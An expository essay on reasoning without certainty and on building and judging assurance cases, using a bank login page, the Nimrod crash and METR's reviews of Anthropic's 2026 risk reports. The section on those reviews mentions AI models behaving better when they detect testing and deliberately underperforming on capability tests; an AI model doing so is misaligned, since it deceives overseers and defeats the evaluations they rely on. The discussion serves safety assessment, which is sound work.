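*Logical Induction* compares the reasoner to a stock market. Each statement is a share that is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means that the reasoner thinks the statement is 50 percent likely, and it must buy or sell at that price. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast and can lose only a limited amount. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from it over time.

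This condition has many consequences. Consider statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", about digits that nobody has calculated yet. As far as anyone can tell, the digits behave as if random. If the reasoner kept pricing shares in these statements at 20 cents, a trader could sell one of each. He would collect 20 cents per share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents a share. His profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices must settle near 10 cents. Similarly, the price of any provable statement must approach \$1, since traders would otherwise keep buying it for less than it pays out.

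Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. If a market paid out only on proof, shares in these statements would be worthless. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's holdings in every world consistent with simple logic and the theorems proved so far. In each such world, either the statement or its denial is true, so a trader who holds one share of each has \$1. The two prices therefore add up to \$1, and an unprovable statement can keep a price above zero.

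Garrabrant and colleagues also show that logical inductors come to strongly trust their own reasoning. This is further evidence against Hume's regress, because such a reasoner can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without losing confidence in everything.

Logical induction describes doubt about statements that nobody has proved yet. It assumes that the process supplying the theorems makes no mistakes, so it does not model the possibility that a proof checker has accepted a false proof. Modeling that possibility requires separate probabilities for "the checker accepted this file" and "the theorem is true", much as Garber would assign them. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so the probabilities may be inaccurate at any particular time.

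### Can assurance come in degrees?

We can be more or less confident that a text is a proof, but an incomplete proof is not a proof. Kim and Kang (2026) base a theory of learning on this in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*. Suppose a machine estimates the chance of rain. In their view, it has learned the true chance only if its estimates converge on the true value and it can derive, from mathematics and its records, that they will. They call a machine that meets only the first condition a "lucky guesser".

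Kim and Kang explain why 90 percent assurance of convergence would not be enough. Like a security claim, convergence covers infinitely many cases, so only a derivation can establish it, and a derivation either exists or doesn't. They also prove that a machine that converges without this assurance must allow infinitely many times that its forecast may be wrong, even if it never is. One objection is that requiring certainty forbids a machine to admit mistakes. Kim and Kang answer that the machine has to be certain only of where its estimates are heading, and that any single estimate may still be wrong.

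In their paper on security, Kang and Kim call a claim *assured* when a derivation of it is available in a formal system. The system has to be consistent, and people must choose it before they choose the claim. Otherwise they could assure anything by adding it to the axioms.

The standard is very strict. Kim and Kang do not let a machine assume that its observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, because no finite record can establish that. Most calculations from a clean record need some assumption of this kind, so by this standard they give no assurance about future failures. Their example of successful learning is learning the probability of a sentence in a complete, finite record of everything people have said or written, and no real machine has such a record.

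Assurance in this sense also differs from certainty about the world. A weather station's derivation assumes that its records are true, and Kim and Kang say that their framework doesn't determine when a record is correct. In mathematics, somebody still has to judge whether the system is consistent and whether the derivation the checker accepted is genuine. Even if assurance is all or nothing, a person can be more or less confident that they have it.

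### Knowledge without certainty

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, most philosophers who study knowledge accept that people know things, but also hold that no belief can ever have a conclusive justification. This position, called fallibilism, allows you to know that 53 is prime while admitting a tiny chance that you are wrong.

Infallibilists think that people cannot know something if they might be wrong about it. They point out that "I know the page is secure, but it may have an exploit" sounds like a contradiction. A common reply is that the sentence is misleading rather than false, since people usually mention a possibility only when they think it is worth worrying about.

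Infallible grounds for a mathematical belief are hard to define. If they are grounds that guarantee the belief is true, then any grounds for believing a theorem qualify, even a coin toss, because a theorem is true in every possible case. *Rationalist Infallibilism*, a post on the PhilPapers philosophy forum, accepts this and suggests instead that infallible grounds are those that give the belief a probability of 1. Under standard probability theory, this definition has the same problem, because a logical truth has probability 1 whatever the grounds.

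De Toffoli (2020), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, asks what mathematicians can reasonably demand of each other. Her answer is a *simil-proof*, an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts. Other trained people must be able to follow it, somebody must have checked all its parts and accepted it, and it must broadly meet its intended mathematical audience's standards. A mathematician is justified in believing a theorem if she has a simil-proof of it and can defend that simil-proof when challenged, even if the simil-proof later turns out to contain a mistake.

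One of De Toffoli's examples is Max Dehn, who in 1910 published a proof of a lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces. Others used the lemma to prove many more results. In 1929 Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in the proof, and nobody had a correct one until Christos Papakyriakopoulos published his in 1957. She thinks it plausible that Dehn was justified before 1929, unlike a reckless author who shows his work to no one. But it would be odd to say he knew the lemma was true, even though the lemma was true, because his argument had not established it. The same is true of Kempe and the four-colour theorem.

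She also imagines Gianna, a mathematician whose hunches about theorems are nearly always right but who can give no arguments for them. Gianna may be more reliable than any of her colleagues, but when she is wrong, nobody can find the mistake, whereas other mathematicians found Dehn's. Similarly, if a tester never explained his reports, the bank's security officer could not tell which of his clean reports to doubt, even if he were excellent.

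De Toffoli adds that it would be more accurate to speak of degrees of belief, and that a given argument justifies only a certain range of them. Other researchers have stressed how many mathematicians have checked a proof. De Toffoli replies that it also matters who they are, because their checks are rarely independent.

An infallibilist can accept most of this and still insist that only a genuine proof justifies belief in a theorem. On that account, Dehn never had a justification, though he understandably believed he did. The two sides disagree about whether to call Dehn justified, but neither gives a mathematician a reason to be 100 percent sure that the argument in front of her is a proof.

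### When rounding up does no harm

Yudkowsky points out that people don't need certainty to choose between two options, because they only need to judge that one is better. In practice they also round very small doubts down to zero. For example, a mathematician who uses a well-established theorem doesn't multiply their confidence in the result by 0.999999 to allow for the chance that the theorem is wrong.

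How much this rounding matters depends on what is at stake. If somebody ignores a one in a million chance of losing £100, the expected loss is a hundredth of a penny. For a bank that could lose £1 billion, it is £1,000. A bank that relies on a million separate beliefs, each with a one in a million chance of being false, should expect about one of them to be false.

Certainty is also harmless inside an argument. An engineer can assume that her specification is right and work out what would then be certain, as long as she accounts for her doubt about the specification when she decides how far to trust the result. The assumption becomes harmful when she forgets that she made it and so dismisses a tester who reports an exploit.

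## How is a case for security built and judged without certainty?

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers can use one to set out and keep track of their assumptions. Operators of petrochemical plants, for instance, have to submit one to their regulator (Sujan et al., 2016). Such industries usually call it a safety case. Because the writers claim only that the system is acceptably safe or secure, they can admit that some risk remains, but they have to explain how much and why it is worth taking.

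### A case for the login page

An assurance case has a main claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim. The bank's main claim might be that its login page is secure enough against the attackers in its threat model to open to customers for a year. The engineer argues that a stranger could see an account only by getting a command through the page, guessing the password or finding another way in.

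| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The page never treats a visitor's text as a database command | A search of the code found 14 database commands, all of which keep the visitor's text separate |
| Strangers can't guess passwords | A proof that the page won't check a fourth password after three wrong ones in a row |
| No other entrance leads to an account | The designers' list of every address at which the system accepts logins |

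If the smaller claims are true, and she is right that a stranger has no other options, the main claim follows. Without the argument, a reader would have to guess why a search result, a proof and a list together support the claim of security.

### Looking for defeaters

Reviewers test a case by looking for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) proposed basing confidence in an assurance case on the doubts that people have removed. Someone who has switched on a lamp a hundred times expects it to work again, but checking the bulb, wiring and power supply gives her a different kind of reason to expect this, because it rules out particular ways for the lamp to fail. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

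| Kind of defeater | What it casts doubt on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | A tester sees an account without typing its password |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The code search covered last month's version of the program |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The page limits guesses at each account, but an attacker can spread guesses over many accounts |

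The engineer can deal with the undermining defeater by searching the current version. The undercutting one is more serious because the proof about the password counter is correct but doesn't support the claim. If one customer in 1,000 uses the same popular password, trying it once on each of a million accounts will open about 1,000 of them. She could ban popular passwords and slow the page down when failed logins rise across the whole bank. These measures would reduce the doubt but not remove it, because some lucky guesses would still succeed.

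A formal proof has the same role in a security case as any other evidence. The Software Engineering Institute's slides *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) present a proof as support for the claim that a system has some property, then examine what could be wrong with the claim, the evidence and the inference.

Suppose reviewers raise six doubts about the login page and the engineer removes five. Goodenough and his colleagues would record this as five out of six, but it doesn't mean the page is 83 percent likely to be secure, because the sixth doubt may be fatal. The count also depends on how finely the reviewers divide their doubts. A reviewer could have listed "the code search is out of date" once for each of the 14 commands.

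### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set a more demanding standard in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Assessors should have *indefeasible* confidence in the main claim, meaning they are confident that it is true and that no overlooked doubt would change their minds. The case must record the doubts, or defeaters, that reviewers considered and how the engineers answered them.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want arguments to be mostly deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. The bank's engineer would have to write "a stranger has no other way to see an account" as a separate claim and find evidence for it. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then in the evidence, where assessors can judge each item by its likelihood ratio.

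Developers can't always remove a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about criminals misusing an AI model for cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day, and a defeater casts doubt on the evidence for this. The developers can refute the defeater, reduce the problem, or accept it as a *residual doubt*, part of the risk of releasing the model. For illustration, the paper assumes that monitoring sometimes detects attacks late but never misses them, so it treats the doubt as minor. The paper also notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to choose how strong the evidence must be.

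Minor doubts can add up. If a case leaves 50 of them, each with an independent 1 in 500 chance of being fatal, there is almost a 10 percent chance that at least one is.

### Doubts that nobody has listed

Suppose a customer logs in on a library computer and walks away, and the page never logs anyone out. The next person to sit down sees the account without typing its password, which the bank's specification forbids. That person didn't send a database command, guess a password or use another entrance, so all three smaller claims can still be true. The main claim is false because the engineer's list of ways to see an account was incomplete.

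Reviewers can estimate how many doubts they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer lists 12 doubts and another, working separately, lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If she finds two-thirds of all doubts, her 10 imply that there are 15 in total:

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

Together the reviewers have found 14, so about one is missing. But this estimate assumes that every doubt is equally easy to find. Reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, and doubts that neither would think of don't affect the estimate. The true number missing is therefore often higher.

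Checklists help with doubts that have come up before. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and Hunter (2025) observe that people search for defeaters without any common structure. Their taxonomy sorts real examples into seven broad categories. A reviewer who works through all seven is less likely to forget a familiar problem, though a new kind of problem may not fit any category.

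A security case is indefeasible if no doubt anyone might ever raise would overturn it. Nobody can observe this, just as nobody can observe that a system is secure. In practice, assessors can say only that capable people looked hard for problems and stopped finding serious ones.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, published in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) wrote that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

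The Nimrod's safety case was finished about 18 months before the aircraft was lost. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's explanation that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The review also found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left open about 40 percent of the hazards it identified and left another 30 percent unclassified.

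If a team would have called the aircraft safe even if it were dangerous, its verdict is no evidence of safety. The 30 years of flying were some evidence, but weaker than people thought. Suppose the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind. By the rule of three, such fires probably happened less than once in 100,000 hours, so a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year could still expect one every ten years or so. The RAF had also added air-to-air refuelling equipment in the 1980s, so the early part of the record came from a differently equipped aircraft.

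Asking reviewers how a Nimrod might catch fire would have given them a reason to look for places where fuel could reach a hot pipe, a step they could skip if asked only to show that the aircraft was safe. Searching for defeaters likewise gives reviewers a reason to look for ways a system could fail, although they can turn a list of defeaters into paperwork too. The MAA's *MASSC*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, now has a chapter on such pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

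Sujan and his co-authors cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective regulatory tool. The Nimrod accident doesn't settle whether they are effective, because nobody knows how many accidents other safety cases have prevented.

### Can anyone put a number on a case?

The manager who has to approve the login page would like a single number for confidence in the whole case, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one from judgments about its parts. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a review of these methods, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents had usually shown that a method gave a plausible answer in one example, without running controlled experiments or comparing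 its answers with what happened to real systems.

Rushby (2017) describes a review of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence. The reviewers altered the proponents' own examples to see whether the calculated confidence changed as it should, and found that the methods could produce implausible answers.

Averaging confidence across hazards can hide missing evidence. Suppose an aircraft has ten hazards, and engineers are 99 percent sure that they have controlled each of nine. Nobody has examined the tenth, so it scores zero. The average is still about 89 percent, even though the tenth hazard could be about to cause a fire. Any method that lets good evidence about one hazard make up for missing evidence about another has this fault.

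Defenders of numerical confidence estimates have since developed methods that avoid this problem by adding up doubts instead of averaging confidence. Suppose the main claim requires ten smaller claims to all be true, and there is a 1 percent doubt about each. The total doubt is at most 10 percent, if no two of the doubts overlap, and at least 1 percent, if a single mistake would make all ten claims false together. Confidence in the main claim is therefore between 90 and 99 percent, however the smaller claims depend on each other. If nobody has examined one of them, the lower limit falls to zero.

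This arithmetic is sound but may not be informative. With 200 smaller claims and a 1 percent doubt about each, the lower limit is zero even if engineers have examined everything. The result also depends on the individual judgments and on whether the list is complete. The numbers are most useful for showing which doubts matter most and whether the conclusion would hold if a particular judgment were wrong. Graydon and Holloway's objection applies to using the total alone to decide whether a system should go into service.

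### METR's review of Anthropic's case

AI companies have begun to write cases of this kind about their own models. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which discusses several ways its models might cause a catastrophe. One is *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by an outside reader, points out that the company's previous report had rated this risk "very low".

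The section on misalignment argues for this rating through eight claims. Most of them belong to three lines of evidence.

| Line of evidence | What Anthropic claims | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | The models have abilities that the tests missed, or a larger model gains new ones suddenly |
| Alignment | Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | The models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them |
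| Safeguards | Measures such as monitoring and isolation would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment | Monitoring misses more than the company believes |

Anthropic itself lists the weaknesses in the first two rows among the limitations of its case.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them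 think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject the case for it. In an invented example, a reviewer is already 90 percent sure that the risk is low. She thinks a company with these methods would report "low" 95 percent of the time if the risk were low, and 70 percent of the time if it were higher. After reading the report, she multiplies her odds by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, and her confidence rises from 90 to 92 percent. A finding of low risk adds little confidence when the method might have missed a high one.

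METR gave the most weight to evidence about the models' capabilities, which will also go out of date soonest. That evidence concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, and a more capable model would need a new argument. Evidence of good alignment or strong safeguards might carry over to later models, at least in part. The capability evidence also depends on the alignment evidence. A misaligned model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, so if the alignment evidence is wrong, the capability evidence may be wrong too.

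Jurkovic and his colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument but can't easily find evidence it leaves out.

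METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). That section concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But after comparing the report with extensive private data, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

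Two earlier reviews had also supported Anthropic's conclusions more than its arguments for them. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found several of the smaller claims about Claude Opus 4.6 weak, and relied partly on people having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but tests and experience since the model's release persuaded it otherwise.

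That evidence was not available when Anthropic released the model. A security case is meant to support the decision to release, so it fails if readers can accept it only after months of safe use.

### How much evidence is enough?

The bank's manager has to decide whether to open the login page now or pay for more checking first. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 3 percent chance that somebody will exploit the page during the year, and that this would cost the bank and its customers £2 million. The expected loss is

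$$0.03 \times £2{,}000{,}000 = £60{,}000$$

If the page is worth £500,000 a year to the bank and its customers, opening it is better than never opening it. But the bank could commission an audit first. Suppose each audit costs £20,000, including the cost of the delay, and has a two in three chance of finding an exploit if there is one, independently of other audits. The bank would repair any exploit an audit found.

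| Audits | Chance of a successful attack | Expected loss | Saved by the latest audit | Cost of that audit divided by the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | £60,000 | | |
| 1 | 1% | £20,000 | £40,000 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33% | £6,667 | £13,333 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.11% | £2,222 | £4,444 | 4.5 |

A bank that wanted just to minimize its expected costs would pay for only one audit, because the second would cost more than it saved.

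British law is stricter about risks to people's health and safety. Employers must reduce such risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*. In 1949 the Court of Appeal explained what "reasonably practicable" means, in a case about a miner who had died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if it can show that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

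The court gave no figure for "gross". If the bank applied the same standard to its customers' money, and counted a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, it would pay for a second audit but not a third.

The answer depends heavily on the initial estimate of the chance of a successful attack. If it were 10 percent instead of 3, the third audit would save about £14,800 and cost only 1.35 times that, so the bank would have to pay for it. The engineer should therefore repeat the calculation with the highest chance she finds credible. Three audits by the same firm might also achieve little more than one, because they wouldn't be independent.

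Expected loss is a better guide for a bank, which can repay its customers, than for a decision that could irreversibly harm millions of people. When the possible harm is that large, the expected loss depends almost entirely on the estimate of a tiny probability, and the chance of a flaw in the argument behind that estimate may be larger than the probability itself. The people who benefit may also not be the ones at risk. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British association of safety engineers, has a chapter on arguing that a system's benefits justify its risks.

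More evidence may also show that a system shouldn't go into service. The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure for safety cases includes a step for when a case concludes that the system is not safe enough. If the people writing a case could never reach that conclusion, their approval is as weak as evidence of safety as the Nimrod team's was.

### When to reopen a case

The bank approved its page for one year, against stated attackers, based on the evidence it had. The engineer should write down in advance what would make her reconsider the approval. A successful attack is one reason, but by then customers may have lost money. A change to the program could invalidate the code search, and a new way to reset passwords would add an entrance that isn't on the designers' list. If AI models become much better at finding exploits, the old audits will be weaker evidence of what attackers can do, even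 if nobody has changed the page.

Evidence of security can also turn out to have been wrong from the start. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then retroactively changed its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

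An engineer can reopen a case without starting again, because its structure shows which claims depend on which evidence. If somebody discovers that the code search skipped a file, the engineer must withdraw the claim about database commands, and the main claim, which depends on it, until she has searched that file. The proof about the password counter still holds unless the skipped file contains code that changes the counter.
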